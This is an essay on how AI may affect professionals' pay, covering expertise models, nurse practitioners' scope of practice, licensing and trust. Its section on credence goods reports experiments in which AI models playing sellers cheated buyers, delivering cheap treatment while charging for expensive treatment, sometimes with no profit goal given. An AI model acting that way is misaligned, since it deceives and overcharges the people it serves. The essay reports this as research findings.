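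The effects on pay were smaller than the 18% suggests, though. In Autor and Thompson's charts, expertise requirements mostly moved by no more than 0.3 of a standard deviation per decade, which corresponds to a change in pay of about 5%. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for less than 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. So the model may be right about whether automation raises or lowers pay but still predict poorly what any one profession will earn.

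The evidence on employment is weaker. In the second test, the link between expertise and employment is statistically significant only if Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations whose employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They leave these out because the model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. But these occupations came closest to disappearing, which is what some professionals fear will happen to theirs.

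### Physicians and lawyers

A physician's tasks might include filling in insurance forms, writing up notes, asking about symptoms, making a diagnosis, and helping a patient decide on a risky treatment. If AI takes over the forms and notes, the same people qualify as before, and each can see more patients. Autor and Thompson's model then predicts higher pay.

The prediction reverses if AI takes over diagnosis and leaves the paperwork. Autor and Thompson write that physicians may then earn less as they lose their near-monopoly on diagnosis. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could take on more of the work and might earn more, the possibility behind Autor's 2024 proposal about nurses. Patients in rural areas that struggle to attract specialists could benefit most. All of this depends on the law giving these practitioners a wider scope of practice, which Autor and Thompson expect medical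 associations to resist.

The forecast also depends on diagnosis being the hardest task in the bundle. If helping an 85-year-old decide whether to have an operation is harder, then under the model's strict rules, someone who can't do that doesn't qualify even if AI makes every diagnosis. Diagnosis would then be one of the easier tasks, and automating it would raise physicians' pay. Similarly, a surgeon who no longer has to diagnose still has to operate. The forecast can therefore depend on which of two difficult tasks is harder, and word frequencies are unlikely to settle that.

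AI may affect lawyers in the same firm differently. PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026) cites law as a profession in which AI does basic work, such as summarising documents, and leaves people the tougher tasks. This fits a partner who spends most of the day negotiating and advising clients. But summarising documents and drafting contracts may be a first-year lawyer's hardest tasks. Autor and Thompson similarly expect AI to raise pay for senior software engineers and lower it at entry level, because writing routine code is a chore for senior engineers but the main skill of junior ones. If lawyers' pay changes in the same way, an average for the profession could obscure both the rise and the fall.

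AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) extends the model to include this. One of its examples is a paralegal who uses AI guidance to draft parts of documents that used to require an attorney. In the family business example, AI advice might allow 15 people to structure a sale instead of 5, which would triple the pool of advisers even though people still did all four tasks.

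Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without an AI assistant. They found that AI would bring more newly qualified workers into demanding occupations than into simple ones, except at the very top, where the number drops sharply because hardly anyone is close enough to qualify even with help. But the time AI saves keeps growing with the expertise an occupation requires. In a simulation of the economy that included both effects, pay at the top rose steeply and inequality between occupations increased. If they are right, surgeons would face less competition from newcomers than people in the upper middle of the pay scale would. However, the ratings are a language model's guesses about what AI would change, and Hosseini and Lichtinger say these are hard to validate.

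### When clients don't want more

All the pay rises in Autor and Thompson's model depend on the assumption that the elasticity of demand is greater than one, meaning that clients spend more in total when fees fall. Autor and Thompson chose this assumption to make their main result stand out, because it rules out a shortage of customers as the reason for any fall in experts' pay in the model.

In the family business example, removing the easiest task raised pay by 15% because the elasticity of demand was 2. With an elasticity of 1, pay would not change. With an elasticity of 0.5, pay would fall by 25% if all five advisers stayed, even though AI had taken over only the collecting of papers. If advisers could instead earn their old pay elsewhere, pay would stay the same and about 13% of the jobs would disappear. Losing the easy tasks should therefore benefit lawyers who write tenants' letters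 more than accountants who prepare tax returns, because demand for tax returns is probably less elastic.

A company needs only so much bookkeeping, so if software lets each accounting clerk do more of it, the company needs fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that this is a plausible alternative explanation for the fall in employment. It doesn't directly explain why pay rose, but if companies kept their most experienced clerks and let the others go, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in what an occupation pays from changes in who works in it, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell the two apart.

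On their reading, the knowledge that clerks still needed became more valuable. On the other reading, many clerks lost their work, and the ones who remained had been the more valuable workers all along. MIT Sloan reports that Thompson advises employers that they can often manage this kind of decline by not replacing people who leave. That would hurt people who had hoped to enter the occupation, and they don't appear in its wage statistics.

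### From computers that follow rules to systems that learn

Between 1977 and 2018, about two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared from job descriptions were routine. In professional jobs, these were often the easy tasks, such as filing, entering data and writing standard reports. Computers therefore tended to leave professionals with harder, better-paid work.

AI may not do the same. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that the old distinction between routine and non-routine tasks is no longer enough, because AI can learn rules that nobody has spelled out. Autor and Thompson give the example of an older medical program that diagnoses patients from ten variables. The program can get better at using those ten but will never discover that an eleventh matters, while a system that learns from patient records can.

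Autor and Thompson maintain that nothing in their model is specific to computers. Their logic seems right, since it makes no difference to the tax advisers what kind of machine takes over a task. But professionals benefited from computers largely because of which tasks computers could do, and they may not benefit from AI in the same way. In the Industrial Revolution, machines took over the hard tasks first. Factories made the skills of handloom weavers obsolete and left people the simple work of tending machines, and working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

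Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same pattern after the release of ChatGPT, using hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), wages rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks and fell where it could do the specialised ones. Other descriptions of the study are more cautious. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the rise slight, and Hosseini and Lichtinger report only that advertised wages did not rise where AI lowered the expertise required. So there is some support for the prediction that wages rise when AI does the less skilled tasks, but the evidence that they fall when it does the specialised ones is less clear.

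A rival model in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) gives each worker a different mix of skills, instead of ranking everyone on a single scale of expertise, on which a good enough lawyer could also work as a nurse. When AI takes over one task, the remaining tasks make up more of the job, so workers who are good at those tasks gain. A physician who is good with patients could then benefit from the same software that hurts a colleague whose strength was diagnosis. Freund and Mann project that social skills will become more valuable and analytical skills less so. They also find that workers with moderate exposure to AI gain on average, while those with high exposure lose.

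### If AI can learn any expertise

Autor and Thompson argue that there is no fixed amount of expertise for AI to use up. They call the belief that experts will have nothing left to be expert in, once AI has mastered one specialty after another, the "lump of expertise fallacy". The name comes from the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, so a machine that does some of it must leave less for people. New technologies can create a need for new expertise, as aeroplanes created a need for pilots. About 60% of US workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that had not existed in 1940. US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers as an occupation before 1990 or data scientists before 2018.

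They admit that this may be little comfort to people whose expertise loses its value, because new kinds of expertise usually benefit other people. Few factory workers who lost their jobs to machines became programmers. New expertise may also appear too slowly to make up for the losses.

The reply shows that the pessimists can't assume a fixed stock of things to know. But it doesn't settle whether people or AI systems will learn the new things. A new specialty pays well only while few can do it, and until recently the only competition came from other people, who needed years to catch up. An AI system might learn the specialty from its first practitioners' records. If it can do so within months, new fields could keep appearing without raising anyone's pay for long.

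In the second of Autor and Thompson's two scenarios for the future, AI does every task better and more cheaply than people, and human labour loses all its scarcity value. This goes beyond their formal model, in which some tasks always need a person and unskilled pay rises as automation advances. Some things would still be scarce, such as houses by the sea and social status, but most people would have nothing to sell to buy them. Workers now receive about 60% of the value that industrialised economies produce, and Autor and Thompson worry about who would receive the income in this scenario and how people would find purpose. They also doubt that democracy would last long if most citizens seemed to live off the economy without contributing to it, and they think a crisis could come well before AI makes all human work obsolete.

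They don't expect this soon. They are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will still work, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. Because they can't rule it out, they suggest giving everyone an ownership share in companies and machines from birth, so that people would have an income even if their skills became worthless. For people whose expertise loses only part of its value, they propose wage insurance. An earlier US programme paid certain workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner than similar ineligible workers and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments.

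## The case that nurses and other mid-level professionals gain

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), an essay for the magazine Noema, Autor argues that AI could help people with solid but shorter training, such as nurses, make some of the decisions that doctors, lawyers and other elite experts now keep to themselves. More people would have good jobs, medical and legal services would cost less, and the elite professions would lose part of their monopoly. Autor would much prefer this future to one in which human skills are worthless.

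In the working-paper version, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), David Autor calls his thesis that AI could benefit mid-level professionals "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". He thinks the outcome depends on choices by governments, employers, universities and workers' organisations, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if hospitals used AI only to cut staff. Evidence that nurses can't safely do more of a doctor's work, or that AI doesn't help them do it, would count against him.

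### Artisans, clerks and professionals

Autor bases the argument on a history of three kinds of expertise. Before factories, an artisan needed to know the steps of the craft and how to adapt them to each piece. If a blacksmith made two muskets from the same design, no part of one would fit the other, because he filed each part to fit its own gun. Factories broke this work into simple steps, and the artisan's skill lost most of its value.

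As machines and offices became more complicated, employers needed people who could read, calculate and follow exact procedures. Autor calls this "mass expertise". Machinists, typists and bookkeepers had it, often with only a high school diploma, and their wages helped build a new middle class. But employers rarely wanted their judgement. The management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor wrote in 1911 that managers planned each workman's task at least a day ahead and usually gave him complete written instructions.

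Computers took over much clerical work because they are very good at following complete written instructions. They helped doctors, lawyers and managers, whose "elite expertise" combines procedure with judgement, as the artisan's did, by letting them find information faster and spend more of their time deciding what to do with it. Their pay rose steeply. Many people who would once have become clerks went into cleaning, catering and care work instead, and competition from them held down wages that were already low. Easier access to information did not flatten the hierarchy, as some technologists had hoped, because few people had the training to make decisions with that information.

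Autor thinks AI could reverse this, because it can help with the judgement itself. He cites a study of customer service agents in which AI suggestions raised productivity by about 14% and helped new agents reach in three months a level that used to take ten. In an experiment on office writing, the weakest writers using ChatGPT did about as well as the median writer without it. Neither task is much like treating a patient, and Autor acknowledges that radiologists in another experiment gained nothing from AI because they didn't know when to trust it.

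He expects AI to help only people who already have a foundation. To explain why, he imagines replacing the fuse box in his 19th-century house with the help of a YouTube video. His fuse box differs slightly from the one in the video, and he risks a shock or a fire. An electrician could use the same video safely. Similarly, an experienced nurse might learn to use a new type of catheter with AI guidance, but an untrained person would be in trouble as soon as something unexpected happened.

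### How nurses came to diagnose and prescribe

Autor's main example, the nurse practitioner, does not involve AI. In the early 1960s, some American nurses and doctors saw that the country was running short of primary care physicians while nurses had skills they weren't using. The nurse Loretta Ford and the paediatrician Henry Silver started the first training programme at the University of Colorado in 1965. The new profession also needed a certification system and changes in state law, which the American Medical Association (AMA), the main lobby for US physicians, fought hard.

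Autor attributes the expanded role of nurse practitioners mainly to institutional changes, with some help from information technology. He cites a 2012 study in which electronic records gave nurse practitioners quicker and fuller information about patients and made it easier to communicate with other clinicians. But by then they had been treating patients for decades, for much of that time with paper charts. An AI system that diagnoses correctly would not by itself create a training programme or change a state's law.

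The law has widened slowly. Under what Americans call full practice authority, nurse practitioners can diagnose, order tests and treat without a contract with a physician. By March 2026, 27 states had adopted it, according to a bill before the New Jersey Legislature (2026). Some states let nurse practitioners work independently only after a certain number of hours of practice, as in these three cases from Becker's Physician Leadership's *The NP scope-of-practice policy whiplash* (2026):

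| State | Experience required | What it allows without a physician |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Over 5,000 hours, about two and a half years full time | Primary care and behavioural health care, permanently since 2026 |
| New York | Over 3,600 hours, under two years | Independent practice, but the law expires in July 2030 |
| Oklahoma | 6,240 hours of supervised prescribing, about three years | Prescribing, including some controlled drugs, since November 2025 |

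Physicians won in other states. AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) lists six that defeated bills in 2026 to remove physicians' involvement. One of them, Tennessee, had committed to full practice authority under a federal programme that funds rural health care, according to the council of state nursing boards (NCSBN, 2026).

Despite these restrictions, the profession has grown quickly. Autor reports that the number of employed nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and that their median pay in 2022 was $125,900, about 55% more than registered nurses earned. Nearly all nurse practitioners have at least a master's degree, so their success shows only that work can move from one highly educated group to another, but Autor also hopes to improve the jobs of people who never finished college.

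### Quality, cost and pay

If physicians see the sickest patients, a simple comparison of outcomes will make nurse practitioners look better than they are. Mary Mundinger and colleagues (2000) avoided this problem in *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* by randomly assigning 1,316 patients in New York to a nurse practitioner or a physician, with both groups of clinicians given the same authority. After six months, the two groups of patients did not differ significantly in overall health. This is good evidence about routine care, though six months is too short to reveal many missed diagnoses.

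In emergency departments, where cases are often harder, physicians did better on average than nurse practitioners. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration, which had recently let nurse practitioners work without supervision. The sample covered 1.1 million cases at 44 sites, with 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest*. Chan and Chen couldn't randomise the patients, so they relied on near-random differences in who treated them. They found that nurse practitioners used more resources and more of their patients had a preventable hospital stay within 30 days. The size of the gap depended on how complex and severe the case was.

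However, performance varied even more within each profession than between the two. If a hospital picked one nurse practitioner and one physician at random, the nurse practitioner would perform better 38% of the time, compared with 50% if the professions were equally good. A hospital can therefore learn something about how well a clinician will do from her licence, but it might learn more from a record of her results.

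Lower pay doesn't guarantee cheaper care. Suppose a 15-minute visit costs $60 with a physician and $20 with a nurse practitioner, a saving of $40. If the nurse practitioner sends one extra patient in ten for a $500 scan, that adds an average of $50 per visit, which is more than the saving. In an earlier abstract of *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen wrote that the cost of nurse practitioners' lower productivity exceeded the difference in pay, but the abstract of their 2025 revision omits this claim. AI could reduce the extra cost by helping nurse practitioners recognise patients who don't need a scan. But it would narrow the productivity gap between the professions only if it helped nurse practitioners more than it helped physicians. The study can't show whether it would, because its data end in January 2020.

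The evidence on pay mostly supports Autor. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Morris Kleiner and three colleagues, 2014) compared states with stricter and looser rules. Where only physicians could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and physicians earned more. Stricter rules also raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance. Those are crude measures of quality, since few check-ups end in a death or a lawsuit. But the results suggest that when the law lets nurse practitioners do more, some income shifts to them from physicians, and patients pay less.

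### Four jobs with an AI diagnosis or draft

Suppose that AI could supply a reliable diagnosis or a sound legal draft. In the United States, the effect on four jobs might look like this:

| Job | What she could do with AI | What the law would have to allow | What would stay with the physician or lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | Examine a patient, check that the diagnosis fits and start standard treatment | Diagnosing and prescribing, at least for common conditions | Unusual cases and risky treatments |
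| Nurse practitioner | Manage complicated patients whom she now refers to others | Practice without a physician's agreement, in the states that still require one | Most surgery and the hardest specialist decisions |
| Pharmacist | Identify a common infection and supply the medicine in one visit | Prescribing on the basis of her own assessment | Patients who need a full examination or whose symptoms don't fit |
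| Paralegal | Check a draft against the client's papers and advise on what to send | Legal advice without a lawyer's supervision | Most court work, difficult negotiations and unsettled questions of law |

The registered nurse's role would expand the most. If the woman with the bladder infection came to her, she could take a urine sample and press on the woman's back to check whether the infection had reached the kidneys, while a chatbot can only ask whether it hurts. The nurse practitioner may already diagnose and treat this patient, so she would gain mainly from harder cases, such as a man with diabetes, kidney disease and eleven prescriptions. She might also lose her simplest patients to the nurse and the pharmacist.

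The pharmacist's case suggests that a cheap, reliable answer isn't always enough to win a profession the authority to act on it. A throat swab for strep costs a few dollars and gives a result in minutes. "Test to treat" laws let pharmacists prescribe based on simple tests like this one. The AMA opposes these laws and reports that Washington and Tennessee rejected such bills in 2026.

A paralegal could check a letter that AI has drafted about a tenant's deposit against the lease and the photographs. In most states a lawyer would still have to supervise her, so her law firm might get much of the benefit. But Arizona licenses "legal paraprofessionals" to advise clients and appear in court in certain kinds of cases. A paralegal who qualified there could charge the tenant directly.

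Physicians and lawyers would keep the unusual cases and often the responsibility for other people's work. They would have fewer easy cases, so their average case would be harder than it is now. As in Autor and Thompson's model, whether they earned more or less per hour would depend on whether AI had taken over their hardest task.

### Competition from below

Nurses who move into a higher-paid role may lower the pay of those already in it. Suppose registered nurses earn $40 an hour and nurse practitioners earn $60, and newcomers push the nurse practitioners' rate down to $50. A registered nurse who moves up still gains 25%, but an existing nurse practitioner loses 17%. Both are mid-level professionals, so an average for the group would hide the conflict between them.

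Autor replies that demand for health care seems almost limitless and will grow further if AI makes it cheaper. Rich countries are also ageing, and he expects them to run out of workers before they run out of jobs. The experience of nurse practitioners fits this, since they still earned well after their number had nearly tripled. But they needed years of graduate training, which limited how fast newcomers could enter the profession. If AI shortened that training to a few months, people could enter much faster and pay could fall more.

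### Does the AI need a nurse at all?

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla question whether AI needs a clinician to work with it. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing standard treatments and managing chronic diseases. They also argue that once AI is consistently better than people, a person who tries to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. Their essay is about physicians, but this argument presumably applies to nurses too.

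The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, rejected Emanuel and Khosla's claim. According to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, and he denied that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, also urged caution, citing medicine's decades of trying to improve care by measuring it. Trials of clinicians with and without AI can test part of the claim, but patients' preferences are a separate question.

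Autor answers that someone with training must be there when a procedure goes wrong, and that robots able to do such work in unpredictable places are still far off. This applies more to a nurse who puts in catheters than to one who spends the day in a consulting room. All five of Emanuel and Khosla's tasks consist mainly of asking, reading and deciding, and they make up much of a nurse practitioner's work in primary care. Nurse practitioners, Autor's model profession, may therefore be more exposed to AI than the registered nurses from whom the profession recruits. Autor was also writing in early 2024, when he could still describe AI as untrustworthy with facts and numbers. If AI gets better at recognizing unusual cases, there will be less need for nurses to catch them.

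### What physicians' associations want

The AMA wants physicians to supervise both nurses and AI. In June 2026 its delegates adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and that physicians should oversee its use in patient care. Autor, by contrast, wants AI to assist people who aren't physicians. If every AI diagnosis needed a physician's oversight, a nurse could use the tool to work faster but not to make her own decisions.

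The AMA opposes independent practice by nurse practitioners on grounds of patient safety. Physicians have much longer training, and the AMA cites figures from the veterans' hospitals showing that nurse practitioners' patients had 11% longer stays and 20% more preventable hospitalisations than emergency physicians' patients. Those figures come from an earlier version of Chan and Chen's study. They are a serious argument against putting nurse practitioners in charge of difficult emergencies, but they provide little evidence about treating strep throat. The average gap is also consistent with the finding that the nurse practitioner did better in 38% of pairs.

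The association also has money at stake, as Kleiner's results on physicians' pay suggest, and it is effective at defeating bills. In *More than 150 scope-creep bills defeated in 2025* (2025), the AMA counts those that it and its allies helped to stop, which concerned pharmacists, optometrists and psychologists as well as nurses. It also argues that most nurse practitioners are content with the present arrangement. The Texas Medical Association's *Majority of Nurse Practitioners Satisfied with Physician-Led Health Care* reports that 95% of the 502 nurse practitioners in the AMA's survey worked in a team led by a physician. But many states require nurse practitioners to have an agreement with a physician, so working in such a team may not be a choice.

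### What nurses' unions fear

The largest US nurses' union expects AI to replace some of nurses' own judgement, even though the technology could also give them some of the doctors' work. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* describes software that writes a patient's care plan step by step, which registered nurses used to do themselves. Other software sends alerts that nurses must answer even when they can see that the patient is fine, and misses patients whose skin colour or breath would have worried an experienced nurse. The union also fears that if a nurse follows a wrong recommendation, the hospital and the software company will refuse responsibility and she may lose her licence.

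A nurse who carries out a software-generated plan is in much the same position as Taylor's workmen, who followed written instructions. Autor's proposal requires AI to advise nurses and leave the decision to them, but a hospital can buy the same software and tell its nurses to obey it. Autor would agree that this is a choice, since he insists that AI will not decide how people use it. The union replies that hospitals make that choice and want to save money.

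National Nurses United also objects that hospitals will use AI to push care onto less-skilled workers. Autor's argument also applies one level down. If AI can help a nurse do part of a physician's job, it may help an aide do part of a nurse's job, and the nurse has the same reasons to object that the physician had. In both cases the warning about safety may be correct even though the people giving it would lose money.

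Some nurses have taken these worries to the picket line. During a strike in New York in early 2026, they carried signs that read "Pay me like one of your AI robots" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*). The American Nurses Association (2026), a professional body, has instead called for guardrails that nurses would help design.

### Who may be called a nurse

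Two states have passed laws to stop machines from using nursing titles. Oregon's governor signed the first, *House Bill 2748* (2025), in June 2025. It bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using eight titles, such as "registered nurse", "nurse practitioner" and "certified nursing assistant". The original bill also covered "nurse" on its own, but the Senate replaced that title with the list.

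Washington went further with a law, in force since June 2026, that prohibits nonhuman entities from using the word "nurse" by itself, or any other words or signs that suggest they hold a nursing licence. The bill passed the House 87 to 8 and the Senate 46 to 2. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2155* (2026) records no testimony against it. Supporters told legislators that patients deserve to know who or what is advising them, and that nobody can hold an AI system accountable when something goes wrong.

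The Washington State Nurses Association's *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026) interprets the Washington law as reserving nursing services for licensed humans too. But both states' new prohibitions on nonhuman entities apply to the titles they use. A hospital can still buy software that writes care plans, as long as nobody presents it as a nurse.

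## The case that trust, liability and licences protect the professions

People who expect the established professions to keep their position stress accountability, as the supporters of Washington's law on nursing titles do. They say a doctor or lawyer is supposed to put the client's interests before her own, and the client can sue her or report her to a licensing board if she doesn't. Pharmacists, courts and banks also accept her signature. A chatbot's 25-cent answer includes none of this, so professionals' fees might not fall even when everybody has the knowledge.

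### What a patient buys besides knowledge

*Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), by the economist Kenneth Arrow, argues that uncertainty explains why medical care is so unlike other markets. American doctors at the time hardly advertised or competed on price, and patients expected them to recommend a treatment without thinking of their own income. A patient can't try out an operation before she buys it, and most people are seriously ill too rarely to learn from experience. She also can't work out what a doctor's information is worth to her without already having it.

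Arrow wrote that in an ideal world, patients could insure themselves against treatment that fails. They would then in effect pay only for results, and wouldn't mind how much more the doctor knew. Since hardly anyone can buy such insurance, trust takes its place. The patient lets the doctor decide, and the doctor accepts a duty to use his knowledge for her benefit. Arrow called this duty "part of the commodity the physician sells". The patient can't inspect it, so doctors avoid seeming motivated by profit. Arrow suggested that this was also why profit-making hospitals had only about 3% of American hospital beds in 1958.

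Arrow added in a footnote that doctors may once have known little more than their patients. The market depended on both sides believing that doctors knew more. If doctors had their patients' trust before they had much useful knowledge, they might keep it after that knowledge becomes cheap. But a fee that depends on a belief is vulnerable, because patients may come to think they can get the same knowledge from a chatbot, whether or not they can.

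### A dentist who can overtreat

Economists have since worked out in detail how the seller of a credence good can cheat. Suppose a dentist can repair a tooth with a filling, which costs her $20 in time and materials, or with a crown, which costs her $60. A crown fixes any tooth, but a filling fixes only minor damage. Half of her patients have minor damage, and no patient knows whether she is one of them. What a purely selfish dentist would do depends on her prices:

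| Price of a filling | Price of a crown | Profit on a filling | Profit on a crown | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $90 | $10 | $30 | Crowns every tooth |
| $50 | $70 | $30 | $10 | Fills every tooth, even those that need a crown |
| $30 | $70 | $10 | $10 | Has no reason to cheat |

At the prices in the top row, a patient with minor damage pays $60 more than she needed to, and the dentist does $40 of unnecessary work. At the prices in the bottom row, a patient who knows the dentist's costs has some reason to believe the dentist.

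Equal profits help only if the patient can tell which treatment she received. A driver usually can't see whether the mechanic replaced a part, so the mechanic can do the cheap job and bill for the expensive one. If the law makes sellers liable for repairs that fail, they can no longer get away with doing too little, but they can still do unnecessary work or overcharge.

A chatbot that reads X-rays correctly could tell a patient that she needs only a filling. The dentist would then find it harder to sell her a crown, but she still wouldn't know whether the dentist had done the filling well.

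### An experiment in which every expert knows the answer

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested a market like dentistry in a series of online experiments. Every seller got a free, perfect diagnosis of every buyer, so knowledge wasn't scarce and sellers differed only in price and honesty.

Each market had four sellers and four buyers and used the dentist's costs divided by ten. Sellers posted two prices. Buyers saw the prices and either chose a seller or stayed out of the market and got 1.6. If the seller solved a buyer's problem, the buyer got 10 minus the price. In one version, the market had no rules. In a second, sellers had to bill for the treatment they gave, and in a third, they had to solve the problem. About 300 people played as sellers and 300 as buyers, for small amounts of real money. In other rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, played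 the sellers or both the sellers and the buyers.

| Share of buyers who chose a seller | No rules | Seller must solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| People selling to people | 66% | 78% |
| AI selling to people | 44% to 50% | 77% to 78% |
| AI selling to AI | 0% | 100% |

A rule that the bill must match the treatment made no difference when people sold to people. Most human sellers were honest even though the game was anonymous and cheating carried no penalty, but about 30% planned to cheat at least one buyer. The AI sellers that dealt with people had instructions to earn as much as possible, and when no rule prevented it, they always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. That is weak evidence of how a medical chatbot with other instructions would behave. But in the markets without people, the model also tended to cheat when Erlei gave it no goal.

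Without rules, buyers as a group earned 7.4 with human sellers and 3.6 with the basic version of the AI, while the sellers' side earned 3.2 with humans and 5.2 with AI. A business could therefore profit from replacing its experts with AI even if its clients were worse off.

These results support the view that clients value a human expert's honesty, but buyers were as willing to go to an AI as to a person once sellers had to solve the problem. If AI companies accepted liability for their answers, human professionals might therefore lose much of the advantage that their honesty gives them.

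Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. In some rounds they could also choose its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the combined earnings of seller and buyer. When buyers could see the goal, 80% chose a seller, compared with 66% when they couldn't, and the market achieved 74% of the possible gains instead of 52%. Sellers whose AI openly aimed at combined earnings attracted the most buyers, and sellers who made their own decisions lost customers. A professional who uses AI could win clients from one who doesn't, provided that clients can verify the AI's goal. Buyers in the experiment could rely on the goal they were shown, but any real company could claim on its website that its AI puts the client first.

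A newer model didn't solve the problem. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. The buyers soon returned to the market because prices had fallen, but the sellers kept cheating unless their instructions told them to care about the buyer. Letting buyers recognise a seller who had cheated them had only small and inconsistent effects.

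### Patients who ask a chatbot before they see the doctor

Patients often consult both a chatbot and a doctor. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Chinese public hospitals earn much of their income from the medicines they sell, so they have a reason to overprescribe. In June 2025 the researchers randomly offered a chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with 117 of the hospital's physicians, and compared 11,666 visits.

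Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the offer lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription from 87% by 4.6 percentage points, and raised the share with a diagnostic test from 23% by 2.7 points. These effects were largely absent among physicians who stressed their own authority. Although patients influenced what doctors ordered, total spending didn't change. This fits the idea that a profession can keep its income after its clients learn more, though the study covered only one month at one hospital.

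The chatbot recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time it mentioned them, but antibiotics only 7.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the developers' fear of lawsuits. A patient harmed by a drug might sue the developer, while the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. Patients who use a chatbot to check on a self-interested doctor may therefore get advice that reflects the developer's interests.

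Patients' trust also fell. Those offered the chatbot said they were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although only 13% of patients answered the survey. Physicians found that patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly but complied less.

### Protection as a rent

Some economists think that licences mainly protect the people who hold them. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the state shouldn't license even doctors. He thought patients could use certificates to see who had trained, then choose for themselves. In an earlier study, Friedman and Simon Kuznets attributed part of doctors' high incomes before the Second World War to restricted entry, which would make that part an economic rent.

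Arrow called those calculations tenuous. He agreed that doctors gain when fewer people can enter the profession, but argued that they could never have won such restrictions unless the public also wanted guaranteed quality. He conceded that licensing makes doctors spend expensive time on tasks, such as vaccinations, that need only a small part of their training.

Arrow also thought the price elasticity of demand for medical care was almost certainly below one. If so, doctors as a group can earn more by providing less care. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% cut in the number of consultations raises the fee by about 23% and total income by 11%.

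The supply of American doctors is still tight. The US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at medical schools awarding the MD degree grew by 34%, according to figures from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. The 34% figure leaves out osteopathic schools, whose graduates are also fully licensed physicians and have become much more numerous. MD schools had 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

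The history of licensing gives some support to both sides. Carollo and colleagues found that states tended to license occupations earlier if mistakes in them could do serious harm, as one would expect if licensing is meant to protect the public. But in nine large occupations, they also found that the chance of regulation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Over time, licensing spread to work where consumers needed less protection.

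Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who wrote *The Licensing Racket*, criticises the boards that issue licences. In an interview for Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she said that most board members belong to the profession they regulate, so they are experts in the work but not in what regulation does. She watched Tennessee's board for alarm installers tell a programmer that he needed an installer's licence for his AI, which recognised the faces of people banned from schools and hospitals. Getting one would have taken months, and he said that by then his competitors had caught up. A medical board has better reasons for caution than a board for alarm installers, but its members would have the same conflict of interest if they had to decide whether software may do their work.

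### Pay, prices and quality

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) gives the broadest estimate of how licences affect pay. Across 44 countries, licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. The share of workers with a licence ranges from 14% in Denmark to 42.5% in India. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) found that in the United States the pay advantage shifted towards professionals between 1983 and 2019, declining for workers without a college education relative to graduates.

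In Carollo and colleagues' model, a licence can raise pay by keeping competitors out or by improving the service so that clients will pay more for it. Higher pay or prices alone therefore don't prove that licence holders are collecting a rent from restricted competition. Researchers also need to know whether quality improved.

Kleiner (2015) concluded in *Our Guild-Ridden Economy* that licensing had raised labour costs and restricted services while bringing relatively limited benefits, as his study of nurse practitioners had suggested. Chiara Farronato and colleagues similarly found that, for plumbers, electricians and other home-service providers hired online, stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

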